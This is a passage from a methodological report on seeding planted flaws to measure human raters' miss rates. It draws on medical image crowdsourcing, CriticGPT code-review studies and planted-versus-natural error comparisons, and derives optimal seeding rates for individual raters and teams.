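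Blasts made up 20% of the unlabeled images for everyone. Among the known-answer images, they made up 20% for about half of the participants and 50% for the rest. If the blasts among the test images count as planted flaws, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Tests 20% positive | Tests 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer images, as a share of all images | 33% | 33% |
| Blasts among the unlabeled images | 20% | 20% |
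| Seeding rate | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Prevalence across all images | 20% | 30% |

The researchers split the app's users into groups at random, and nobody took part in both versions. If one group labeled the unlabeled images differently, the cause was therefore almost certainly the test images or the feedback on them. Most of the laboratory searches changed how often targets appeared in the same images used to count misses. This experiment kept the counted images the same, so it measures how test images affect the way people label other images.

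The comparison has two small weaknesses. The analysis includes only people who labeled at least 200 images, so differences between the groups in who gave up early could affect the results. The researchers also had too few normal cells to reach 20% blasts, so they added rotated copies. In the test images, only the 20% group could see the same normal cell in several orientations, and that extra practice might have slightly reduced its false alarms.

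### Fewer misses and more false alarms

When 20% of the test images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in the unlabeled work and wrongly reported about 10 to 15% of the normal cells as blasts. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer together.

The standard model with two bell curves can roughly estimate the effect of such a shift, starting from a miss rate of 37.5% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, the middle of each range. If balanced tests change only the decision criterion and move it to the point where the two rates are equal, both would be about 23%. In 1,000 unlabeled images, missed blasts would fall from 75 to 46 and false alarms would rise from 100 to 185, or about three extra false alarms for each extra blast found.

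That trade-off might be worthwhile in cancer screening, but it gets much worse as positives become rarer. If only 1% of the images were blasts, the same shift would reduce misses from about four to about two per 1,000 images but raise false alarms from 124 to 229, which is more than 70 extra false alarms for each extra blast caught.

The prizes probably contributed to the shift. The leaderboard ranked participants who answered yes or no by their accuracy on the test images. Under the same model, when 20% of images are blasts, the most accurate strategy is to miss about 58% of them and wrongly report only 5% of normal cells. When half are blasts, the most accurate strategy has both error rates at 23%. So the first group had a financial reason to miss even more blasts than it did, and the experiment can't separate this incentive from the effect of seeing blasts more often. A developer who pays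 raters for overall accuracy on a test with few flaws may be paying them to overlook flaws.

### Why more votes did not remove the misses

Platforms often collect several labels for each item and keep the majority answer. Epping and colleagues did this with nine randomly chosen yes-or-no answers per image. In the group whose tests were 20% positive, the majority mistook fewer than 3% of the normal cells for blasts but still missed 28% of the blasts. Voting removed most of the false alarms but only about a quarter of the misses. When half the tests were positive, the majority also missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and its errors were again more balanced.

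Voting works best when raters make different mistakes. If each of nine raters independently missed 35 to 40% of blasts, the majority would miss 17 to 27%. The majority actually missed 28%, just above that range, which suggests that some blasts were hard for many of the raters.

The formula for three raters shows when voting stops helping. If each rater independently misses a flaw with probability $m$, the majority misses it when all three do or when exactly two do:

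$$P(\text{majority misses}) = m^3 + 3m^2(1-m).$$

This is smaller than $m$ when $m$ is below one-half and larger when $m$ is above it. Adding raters strengthens the effect in both directions:

| One rater misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of nine misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |

Epping and colleagues found a real case of a miss rate above one-half in data from an earlier experiment, *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021). In one part of it, 57 students classified blood cells. They practiced with feedback, then did two blocks of 80 images in which half were blasts. After that, one group did 12 blocks in which only 10% were blasts. The students knew the prevalence before each block but received no more feedback. In the 10% blocks, that group missed 51.1% of the blasts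 on average, and the miss rate of the majority vote rose as the number of votes increased from one to seven. In another part, with 39 students and prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%, more votes reduced both misses and false alarms.

The students' average accuracy was 68% at 50% prevalence and 67% at 10%, according to the slides of Trueblood (2022), *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*. Tracking only accuracy would not have revealed that their errors shifted from false alarms to misses.

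The formula applies to each flaw separately, so voting may not help with every flaw even when the average miss rate is below one-half. If 20% of raters miss a particular flaw, a majority of seven will miss it only 3% of the time, but if 60% miss it, the majority will miss it 71% of the time. If most of a team never check citations, collecting more ratings will only make the majority more likely to pass invented ones.

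The mix of test questions can change majority labels outside medicine too. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether products matched a shopper's search. The correct answer was "not matching" for 83% of the ordinary results. Across five versions of the job, the share of known-answer questions with that answer ranged from 8% to 84%. Workers found out when they got one of these questions wrong.

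As "not matching" became more common in the tests, individual workers gave that answer more readily, and the share of non-matching results they labeled correctly rose from 70% to 83%. Individuals were most accurate, at 79%, when the test mix was close to the mix in the ordinary work. But the majority vote of five workers was most accurate with the most even test mix, at 87.7%, compared with 85% when the test mix was close to that of the ordinary work.

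That advantage of less than three points is weak evidence for balanced tests, because each mix had only one group of workers and the tests also determined who could stay. The share of workers who passed the initial training ranged from 72% to 93%, so the groups may have differed in skill as well as in what they had learned to expect. The effect on individual workers is larger and follows the test mix closely.

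### From the labels to the trained model

Epping and colleagues then used the majority labels to train image classifiers. They took a neural network already trained to recognize everyday objects and trained it further on about 80% of the unlabeled images. They then scored it on the remaining images against the correct answers. They repeated this 100 times for each kind of label, dividing the images differently each time.

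The classifiers reproduced most of the raters' bias. The yes-or-no labels from the group with 20% positive tests missed 28% of blasts, and classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. Classifiers trained on labels from the group with balanced tests missed fewer blasts and raised slightly more false alarms, as the raters in that group had.

The drop from 28% to 24% is small, equal to about six of the 150 blasts in the unlabeled set. A plausible explanation is that a classifier can't easily learn an isolated mistake, such as one blast labeled normal among many similar cells labeled correctly. But if raters usually miss a certain kind of blast, the classifier can learn to miss it too. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the 100 repetitions all drew on the same cells and raters.

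The classifiers were never trained on the test images. Removing planted flaws from an AI system's training data likewise keeps out only the artificial errors. The planted flaws may already have changed how raters judged the other outputs, and those judgments stay in the data. A developer who compares models trained before and after a change in the seeding rate should therefore expect some of the difference to come from changes in the raters' judgments.

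Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can reduce misses without planting more positives. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2023) compared the two in an earlier study of 400 people, *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*. Individuals were right 66.3% of the time with either kind of answer, but their combined answers were right 88.2% of the time with probabilities and 82.9% with yes-or-no answers. In the DiagnosUs experiment, half of the participants gave probabilities. When 20% of the test images were positive, the researchers used the known-answer images to correct first each person's probabilities and then the group's averages. The first correction alone raised individuals' miss rate to 58%, but after both, the group missed about 9% of blasts and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

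### Permanent programs and temporary audits

Test images and unlabeled images arrived in random order, and feedback appeared only after an answer, so participants presumably used the same criterion for both. If the two sets are equally difficult, the miss rate on the balanced test images should be close to the miss rate on the unlabeled images shown with them. A developer can't use that rate to predict what the same people would miss with a different test, because the test changed how they worked.

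This is not a measurement problem for a developer who plans to keep the dense tests permanently, because the raters will always work under the conditions in which they were tested. The developer may want the lower miss rate, but has to decide whether it is worth the extra false alarms, which become bad training data. Airport testing programs for screeners are also permanent, although their seeding rates are much lower.

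A temporary audit, however, can be misleading. Suppose raters normally work with tests that are 20% positive and miss 37.5% of flaws, and that balanced tests would lower this to 23%, as in the calculation above. A developer who switched to balanced tests for two weeks would measure 23%, then return to the old tests and wrongly assume that raters still missed only 23% of flaws. Labels collected during the audit would also follow a different standard from earlier ones.

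Raters may not return to their old behavior as soon as the audit ends. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested this on the same app, using blocks of 80 skin images in which 20% or 50% of the images were positive. After a 50% block with feedback, people reported cancer more readily in their next block, whether it began within minutes or more than a day later. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first half. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

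Epping and colleagues recommend using two separate sets of known-answer items. One measures performance and has the same prevalence of positives as ordinary work. The other provides feedback and can have more positives to reduce misses. This is sensible, but raters who see both sets will carry what they learn from the feedback into the measurement, so the result describes ordinary work only if the feedback set is a permanent part of that work. The measurement set should also come without feedback, or it will train the raters too. This set will contain few flaws when natural flaws are rare.

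### Feedback, prizes and a prevalence of 20%

The experiment compared two mixes of test images, so it can't show how either group would have performed with none, which is the usual situation for a developer considering a first audit. Positive images are also not rare at a prevalence of 20%. The student data show that people can miss more than half of the positives at 10%, but neither experiment covers the increases that sparser planting would produce, such as from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 5%.

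Immediate feedback was probably essential to the result. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals judged blood cells without knowing the prevalence of blasts. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter if they received feedback after every image, but neither changed significantly without it. The professionals shifted less than the novices, so expert raters may also be less sensitive to the mix of test items. Planting flaws without giving feedback therefore looks safer, but the students who missed half of the blasts also had no feedback during the main task and knew only how rare blasts were.

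A small experiment with written material suggests that a long run of negative items can have the opposite effect, leading raters to mark too many items as positive. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, asked workers to judge whether each of 30 documents was relevant to a topic, without feedback or test items. When only 10% were relevant and the relevant ones came last, workers wrongly marked many irrelevant documents as relevant. The experiment used one topic and 20 workers for each arrangement, and most of its comparisons were not statistically significant, but the result is consistent with the ethics-board experiment by Levari and colleagues.

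Half of the feedback on DiagnosUs concerned normal cells even in the balanced version, whereas raters who are tested only on planted flaws would get feedback only about flaws. Adding test outputs that experts have confirmed as sound, with feedback on those too, would bring the mix of feedback closer to the mix in ordinary work. Epping and colleagues did not vary how many test images people saw, so their experiment can't show whether occasional one-sided feedback would change raters much.

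The contests also differed from AI rating in their incentives and task. People had volunteered to compete for a top prize of $30, and each image required one decision about one kind of abnormality. A rater of AI outputs looks for many kinds of error in a long answer, so a shift in criterion could show up in which parts the rater checks. The effect may well go in the same direction, but the size of the change in misses on DiagnosUs is a poor guide to how much a given seeding rate would change a rater's work.

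## Errors planted in AI-written code, messages and assessments

The blood cells on DiagnosUs and the cancers in the mammography clinic came from real patients, but researchers testing human raters of AI outputs usually have to invent the flaws. The results then depend on how closely those flaws resemble the errors a model makes on its own. Researchers have planted errors in AI-written code, AI drafts of doctors' messages and AI assessments of teaching. A few have also compared planted errors with natural ones.

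### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) planted flaws in the kind of work that the company's raters did every day. Their paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to write reviews that point out problems in ChatGPT's code. The models are long out of date, but the researchers' methods for making and checking the bugs are still useful to testers.

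A contractor took an answer from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, edited the code to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractor then had an AI critic review the altered code three times and was supposed to check that the critic missed the bug at least once. This rule mostly removes blatant bugs. If the critic catches a bug with probability $q$, the bug passes the check with probability $1 - q^3$, which is 88% for a bug the critic catches half the time and 14% for one it catches 95% of the time. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

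Other contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

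Part of the difference may also have come from the decision criterion, meaning how sure a reviewer had to be before reporting a bug. In a related test on bugs that raters had found earlier, the contractors' reviews contained far fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than the models' reviews. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, so the contractors might have caught more if they had reported every suspicion.

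Every piece of code in the main test had an inserted bug, a seeding rate of 100%. The laboratory searches suggest people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the same contractors might have missed more bugs in their ordinary work. Without any bug-free code, the researchers also couldn't measure the false-alarm rate, so they counted invented problems within each review instead.

The inserted bugs made the reviews easier to score. A second group of contractors rated on a seven-point scale whether each review mentioned the inserted bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the review. They agreed much more on this than on whether a review was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

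### Inserted bugs and bugs that a rater had already found

McAleese and colleagues also collected natural bugs from code that a rater had scored poorly, and identified a clear problem in, during ordinary training work. Contractors who reviewed this code wrote comprehensive reviews more often than those who reviewed code with inserted bugs. The natural bugs were also less severe on average.

The natural bugs were easier partly because somebody had already caught each one. Suppose that half of a model's flaws are easy, with a 10% chance that any given rater misses them, and the other half are hard, with a 70% chance. The miss rate in a test then depends heavily on where the tester gets the flaws:

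| Natural flaws in the test | Share that are easy | Miss rate of a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 40% |
| Only those that a first rater caught | 75% | 25% |
| Only those that a first rater missed | 12.5% | 62.5% |

So a tester who reuses errors from old ratings will probably underestimate the miss rate. Inserted bugs could bias the estimate in either direction, because their difficulty depends on who wrote them and how the tester filtered them. In this study, they were harder to find than the bugs that raters had found, but they may not have been harder than natural bugs in general, many of which nobody had found.

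CriticGPT found some flaws that human raters had missed. The researchers ran it on many ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using its review. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a review, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

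A tester could combine errors like these with ones that raters had caught. If the first rater misses 40% of flaws, a test made up of 40% missed flaws and 60% caught flaws would give the correct miss rate of 40%. But the mix would still lack flaws that neither the rater nor the AI critic can find. Contractors may also accept some of the critic's invented problems because they see its explanation.

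When software can check answers, it can find errors to use in a test without anyone having to notice them first. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt hard programming-contest problems many times, until they had both passing and failing solutions to the same problem, as judged by its automatic tests. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which of two solutions was correct, without running the code, and their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. ChatGPT had made these bugs naturally, and they included some that no person would have spotted. But the researchers had picked problems that the model rarely solved, so the bugs were not typical of its everyday work.

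### How a planted flaw gives itself away

A rater may catch a planted flaw because the edit looks odd rather than because the content is wrong. The most obvious case is when the added text names the problem. This happened in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, where Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested ARGUS, an AI system that looks for weaknesses in economic studies. They planted each flaw by adding a sentence that described it in technical terms, and their detector, which looked for the same terms, found all 11 flaws.

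They then planted the flaws in two other ways. For some, they deleted the section, table or figure that a sound study would need. For others, they rewrote a passage to describe a bad method in ordinary language, as if nothing were wrong with it. An automatic test rejected any altered study that still contained the telltale phrases. A simple keyword search then found only 2 of the 11 flaws, while ARGUS found 8.

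Human raters can notice an abrupt change of tone or a sentence that echoes the rating guidelines, even though they don't search for fixed phrases. To plant an overconfident claim, a tester should therefore rewrite the whole passage in the model's usual style instead of just adding "this is definitely true".

McAleese and colleagues looked for subtler traces by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly even though half of the examples were altered, which suggests that the edits left no simple mark, such as unusual spacing. Larger models did steadily better, but that result is harder to interpret because a model can recognize altered code by finding the bug itself.

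Harmless edits would help separate the two explanations. The tester could have the same people rewrite parts of sound outputs without introducing an error. If a model can distinguish these outputs from untouched ones, the editing leaves traces. The tester could also show some of the edited outputs to raters. If the raters raise more false alarms on them than on untouched outputs, some of their catches were responses to the editing.

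Deleting a passage avoids awkward new wording but is hard to do cleanly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations to test whether AI models would notice the gap. About a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 71 passed a check by a panel of AI models. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. A tester who discards the failed attempts is left mainly with facts that are easy to remove cleanly, which may not be the kind that models omit on their own.

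The original text may already contain flaws, which makes false alarms hard to count. Fox and colleagues had AI models check 98 reference notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy.

### Teachers and doctors checking AI drafts

Expert reviewers can miss most planted errors. In *EduPanel*, 12 experts with teaching experience caught 44% of them. The experts reviewed an AI system's scores for 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores, a seeding rate of 28%. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores had been changed on purpose.

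Before analyzing the results, the researchers discarded 8 of the 34 errors, which shows that nearly a quarter of planted flaws can turn out to be unusable. One reason for excluding an error was that spotting it required knowledge from outside the video. This was reasonable for a fair test, but it removed a kind of error that experts can be very bad at catching. When one video placed a step of cell division in the wrong phase, the AI system detected the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them said they did not know enough biology to judge.

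The experts also caught larger errors more often. On a scale of 1 to 5, they caught 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. With the same experts and seeding rate, a tester could therefore have reported a catch rate of either 29% or 55%, depending on the size of the planted errors.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a similar test by Biro and others (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, a seeding rate of 22%. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

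According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the errors were a misspelled medication name, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug. Biro and others suggested that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That fits the low-prevalence effect, but they could not test it because they used only one seeding rate. With only four faulty drafts, a different choice of errors could also have changed the result considerably.

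None of these three studies varied its seeding rate, and they differed in almost everything else:

| Study | Reviewers | Seeding rate | What counted as a catch | Planted flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors reviewing code | 100% | The review mentioned the bug | Fewer than either AI critic caught |
| *EduPanel* | Experts checking AI scores | 28% | The expert disagreed with the score | 44% |
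| Biro and others | Doctors checking drafts | 22% | The doctor fixed the error before sending | About 33% |

The experts in *EduPanel* were given planted errors slightly more often than the doctors and caught a larger share of them, but this doesn't show that the higher rate was the reason. Within *EduPanel*, changing only the size of the error changed the share caught by more than twice the gap between the two studies.

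Fox and colleagues collected other published figures on how well people find missing information. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50% of the omissions. In another, 12 radiologists found an average of 62% of the words missing from reports, with rates from 42% to 92%. Fox and colleagues do not give the seeding rates, so these figures mainly show how much catch rates vary with the task. In a further pair of results, two doctors correctly classified 81% and 69% of medical texts as sound or faulty, but these results don't give a miss rate because accuracy combines misses with false alarms.

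### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

The three studies also differed in what they counted as catching an error. This matters for training because if a rater mentions an error in a comment but still gives the output a high score, that score trains the reward model to rate the output highly.

The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a planted score without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The researchers conclude that experts can recognize a bad output without revising their ratings. But the experts scored each video before they saw the AI's score, so those who noticed that the AI was wrong had no reason to change a score they still believed was right. Of the 312 ratings with a planted error, only about 11 (17% of those revised) moved toward the planted score and away from the correct one.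 Experts who saw the AI's score first might have found it harder to ignore.

A tester who counted any edit as a catch would have greatly overestimated how many errors the doctors fixed. Medical Economics reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but at most 45% sent any given faulty draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least 20% of the doctors made edits but left the error in. They may not have noticed the error, or they may have thought it harmless.

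A tester can measure the effect on training directly by giving the altered output to some raters and the original to others. The difference between their average scores is how much the flaw lowers the rating. If 40% of raters notice a flaw and each takes off two points, the average falls by 0.8. If 40% still notice it but half of them decide it is too minor to affect the score, the average falls by only 0.4.

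### Planted errors compared with the errors models make

The clearest comparison between planted and natural errors tested automated checks rather than human raters. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, the checks withheld at least 70% of the answers with each kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI system produced by itself. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in correct answers to database questions. When an error changed the database query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer to match, so that the text would not contradict the wrong result.

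The checks withheld every error of the four kinds that a fixed rule could detect, such as a query to a nonexistent table. The planted errors that got through were all of the other four kinds, which an AI model had to judge.

Even the figure for natural errors overstates how well the checks caught errors, because they also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. Answers with natural errors were only 8 percentage points more likely to be withheld than correct ones. On a second set of questions, the checks withheld 55% of wrong answers and 49% of right ones.

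This is probably because the planted errors came from the same list of failures that the checks were built to catch. Natural errors, by contrast, are often valid queries that answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. In the paper's example, a user asks how many sites in one state store a chemical. A sensible query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2, but the true answer is 213 because staff stopped filling in that column years ago.

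Human raters might do better on such errors, especially if they know the subject. But a tester can easily make the same mistake with people by taking the planted flaws from the guidelines the raters trained on. Raters would then know what to look for in the test but could still miss errors nobody had thought to list. A similar problem may partly explain why screeners at the European airport missed smuggled objects about twice as often as projected ones.

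Fox and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They ran three AI checkers on notes with one planted omission and then, with the same settings, on real notes from commercial software:

| AI checker | Planted omissions: notes flagged | Planted omissions: false alarms | Real omissions: notes flagged | Real omissions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole note and gives one score | 8% | 6.5% | 30% | 10% |
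| Checks the note fact by fact | 25% | 3% | 52% | 22% |
| Lists and checks facts within a single prompt | 37% | 6% | 85% | 44% |

The real omissions were not necessarily easier to spot, because the checkers had more chances to flag the notes that contained them. Each altered note lacked only one fact, while the 87 real notes with an omission contained 284 confirmed failures of various kinds, or more than three each. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of catching each flaw would, on average, flag 30% of outputs with one flaw and 66% of outputs with three. Some of the flags counted as false alarms on real notes were probably correct, since the notes counted as clean could contain unconfirmed omissions.

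A tester should therefore decide whether the miss rate is the share of flaws that raters miss or the share of flawed outputs that they accept. When natural flaws occur together in the same output, a test with one planted flaw per output could overestimate how many flawed outputs raters accept, even if it correctly measures how often they miss a single flaw.

How hard an error is for an AI reviewer to catch is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a person. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the 7 that every AI system missed were all deletions. Fox and colleagues also found AI models much worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. But the doctors in the study by Biro and others caught omissions about as often as factual errors. That comparison rests on only four drafts, but it is a reason not to rely entirely on an AI critic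 to choose hard flaws, as the OpenAI contractors did. The critic may select deletions that people find no harder to catch than other errors.

### Why more planted flaws would not help

Some of the difference between planted and natural flaws comes from the mix of types, which a tester can partly correct. If $w_t$ is the share of natural flaws that are of type $t$, and raters miss a share $m_t$ of planted flaws of that type, the estimated miss rate for natural flaws is

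$$m_{\text{natural}} = \sum_t w_t\, m_t.$$

Suppose a tester plants equal numbers of wrong sums, invented citations and missing warnings, and raters miss 10%, 30% and 80% of them, respectively. The plain average is 40%. If missing warnings make up 60% of natural flaws and the other two types 20% each, the average weighted by these shares is 56%.

To apply the correction, people or models must first find natural flaws and count them by type. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* considers estimating the true number of errors of each type by dividing the number found by the share of planted errors of that type that reviewers catch. If they catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, the true number would be about ten times the number found. This fails for types that nobody catches, and it assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to find, which the text-to-SQL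 results give reason to doubt.

Planting flaws more often doesn't help with either problem, just as the airport could not learn how many real threats its screeners missed by projecting more fake ones. Suppose that raters miss 30% of planted flaws and 50% of natural ones. With 81 planted flaws, the tester would typically get an interval of about 20 to 40%, and with 2,000, about 28 to 32%. Both intervals exclude the 50% miss rate for natural flaws, and the narrower one only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The tester would learn more about the gap between the two rates from even a few dozen known natural flaws than from thousands more planted ones.

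## Calculating a seeding rate for one rater and for a team

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It estimates how far a measured miss rate is likely to be from the miss rate in ordinary work, when nobody plants flaws. It assumes that planted flaws are exactly as hard to find as natural ones, although planting more of them doesn't make them more like natural ones.

### Balancing the shift against the sample size

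Let $m(s)$ be the raters' miss rate when the seeding rate is $s$. The tester wants to know $m(0)$ but can only measure $m(s)$, using the $sN$ flaws planted in $N$ reviews. The expected squared error is

$$E(s) = \bigl(m(s) - m(0)\bigr)^2 + \frac{m(s)\,\bigl(1 - m(s)\bigr)}{sN}.$$

The difference $m(s) - m(0)$ is how much seeding changes the miss rate, and the fraction is the sampling variance. The square root of $E(s)$ is the total error in percentage points.

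At low seeding rates, the size of the shift is roughly proportional to $s$, so call it $\beta s$. The top of the fraction hardly changes, so call it $v$. Then

$$E(s) \approx \beta^2 s^2 + \frac{v}{sN}.$$

The error is smallest where the slope, $2\beta^2 s - v/(s^2 N)$, equals zero. Solving for $s$ gives the best rate:

$$s^* = \left(\frac{v}{2\beta^2 N}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The best rate falls as reviews accumulate because extra reviews reduce the sampling variance but not the shift. With eight times as many reviews, the best rate is half as high, so the tester plants four times as many flaws, and the total error is halved. If the tester kept the old rate, the total error could not fall below $\beta s$, however many reviews the raters completed.

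### One rater with 500 reviews and a team with 10,000

To use the formula, the tester needs to know how the miss rate changes with prevalence. Nobody has published such a curve for people who rate AI outputs, so this example borrows one from radiology. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed 30% of cancers at about 1% prevalence and 12% at 50%. A straight line through those two points gives

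$$\Phi^{-1}(m) = -1.175 - 0.142\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is prevalence, the logarithm is its log odds, and $\Phi^{-1}(m)$, the normal quantile, is the miss rate converted to a position on a standard bell curve. These scales keep both rates between 0 and 100%. They also make each doubling of a low prevalence reduce misses by about 3 percentage points.

Suppose 1% of outputs are naturally flawed, and at that rate raters miss 30% of flaws. One rater does 500 reviews, so a team of 20 does 10,000.

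| Seeding rate | Prevalence | Expected miss rate | Planted flaws, one rater | Total error, one rater | Planted flaws, team | Total error, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 27% | 5 | 20.1 points | 100 | 5.5 points |
| 2% | 3% | 25% | 10 | 14.6 points | 200 | 6.1 points |
| 5% | 6% | 22% | 25 | 11.7 points | 500 | 8.6 points |
| 7% | 8% | 20% | 35 | 11.8 points | 700 | 9.7 points |
| 10% | 11% | 19% | 50 | 12.3 points | 1,000 | 11.1 points |
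| 20% | 21% | 16% | 100 | 14.3 points | 2,000 | 13.8 points |

For one rater, the total error is lowest, at nearly 12 points, with a seeding rate of about 6%. Any rate from 3 to 10% gives an error within about a point of that. But 12 points is a large error when the true miss rate is 30%, so no seeding rate gives a good estimate of one person's ordinary miss rate from 500 reviews.

For the team, the best seeding rate is about 1%, and planting too many flaws is a more serious mistake. At a seeding rate of 20%, the tester would report a miss rate of about 16% with a margin of error of only 1.6 points, when the true miss rate was 30%.

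The short formula works well for the team. Going from no planted flaws to 1% lowers the miss rate by 3.3 points, so $\beta$ is about 3.3 and the formula gives a best rate of 1.0%. The formula is less accurate for one rater, where the average slope over the first 5% is about 1.7 and the formula gives a best rate of 3.9% instead of 6%. The curve flattens as flaws become common, so planting a few more does less harm than the average slope suggests. At rates above 1 or 2%, it is safer to calculate the total error at several rates and compare the results.

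### How much depends on the borrowed curve

Reading mammograms is a different task from checking a long answer for errors, and the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. If prevalence caused only about half the difference between 30% and 12%, the curve should be about half as steep.

Raters who get no feedback may also have a flatter curve. In the searches that Caruso and colleagues combined, the decision criterion shifted about one standard deviation more when people received feedback after every item than when they received none. That difference could be small, since its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9.

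The shape of the curve is uncertain too. On the log-odds scale, most of the change happens while flaws are still rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew roughly in proportion to the gap in prevalence, which might mean the change is more even. But their gaps ranged from 25 to 48 percentage points, so they provide little evidence about the difference between 1% and 5%.

The table shows the best rate, with its total error, under several assumptions.

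| Assumption | One rater | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed curve | 6% (11.7 points) | 1% (5.5 points) |
| Half as steep, with 20% missed at 50% prevalence | 13% (8.3 points) | 2% (4.1 points) |
| Same two end points, but an equal change in the normal quantile for each percentage point of prevalence | 10% (7.6 points) | 4% (2.9 points) |
| Borrowed curve, but 5% of outputs naturally flawed | 11% (7.1 points) | 3% (3.1 points) |

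A flatter curve favors denser planting because each extra planted flaw distorts the miss rate less. A larger number of natural flaws also favors it, because the same number of planted flaws then raises prevalence by a smaller proportion. If prevalence had no effect on the miss rate, cost would be the only limit.

A tester who trusted the curve could plant flaws in 20% of outputs and add 14 points to the result. The remaining error would depend on how wrong the curve was, so $\beta$ in the formula would stand for the error in the assumed shift instead of the whole shift. A tester with good evidence about their own raters could therefore plant flaws more often, but correcting raters' scores with a curve from mammography would be hard to defend.

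Planted flaws that are easier to catch than natural ones make the measured miss rate too low, and so does a higher prevalence of flaws. The two errors add up, which favors a lower seeding rate. Harder planted flaws would partly cancel the effect of prevalence, but a tester can't rely on that.

### Ranking raters

A tester who only wants to rank raters can do so much faster with a separate dense session, provided that the shift is similar for everyone. If half of the outputs in a session are flawed, a rater sees 100 flaws in 200 reviews, compared with 2,000 reviews at a seeding rate of 5%. The airport screeners each needed 93 to 189 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, so one such session could plausibly be long enough.

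*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* provides some evidence that people keep roughly the same ranking when targets become rarer. In that experiment, 141 students searched for a letter at 50% prevalence and again at 10%. Their accuracy, calculated as hits minus false alarms, correlated at 0.67 between the two searches. Each search contained only 27 targets, so chance variation in the scores probably lowered the correlation. But both searches used the same displays, and 10% is still far above 1%. The much weaker results for radiologists' test sets suggest that a dense session predicts ordinary work less well when the setting changes too.

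The same students' accuracy at 10% prevalence correlated even more strongly (0.79) with how long they searched before answering "absent". A developer could record how long raters spend on outputs they pass as sound, which requires no planted flaws. Slow raters are not always careful, though, and a rater who learned about the measure could wait before submitting.

Dense sessions can affect a rater's ordinary work. *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016) reports that when people alternated between two searches, changing the target prevalence in one altered performance in the other if the items were identical, but not if they were different. A ranking session would normally use the same kind of outputs as the rater's job, so carryover is likely. To limit it, the tester could hold the session at the end of a project, or at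 least withhold feedback.

### Finding careless raters

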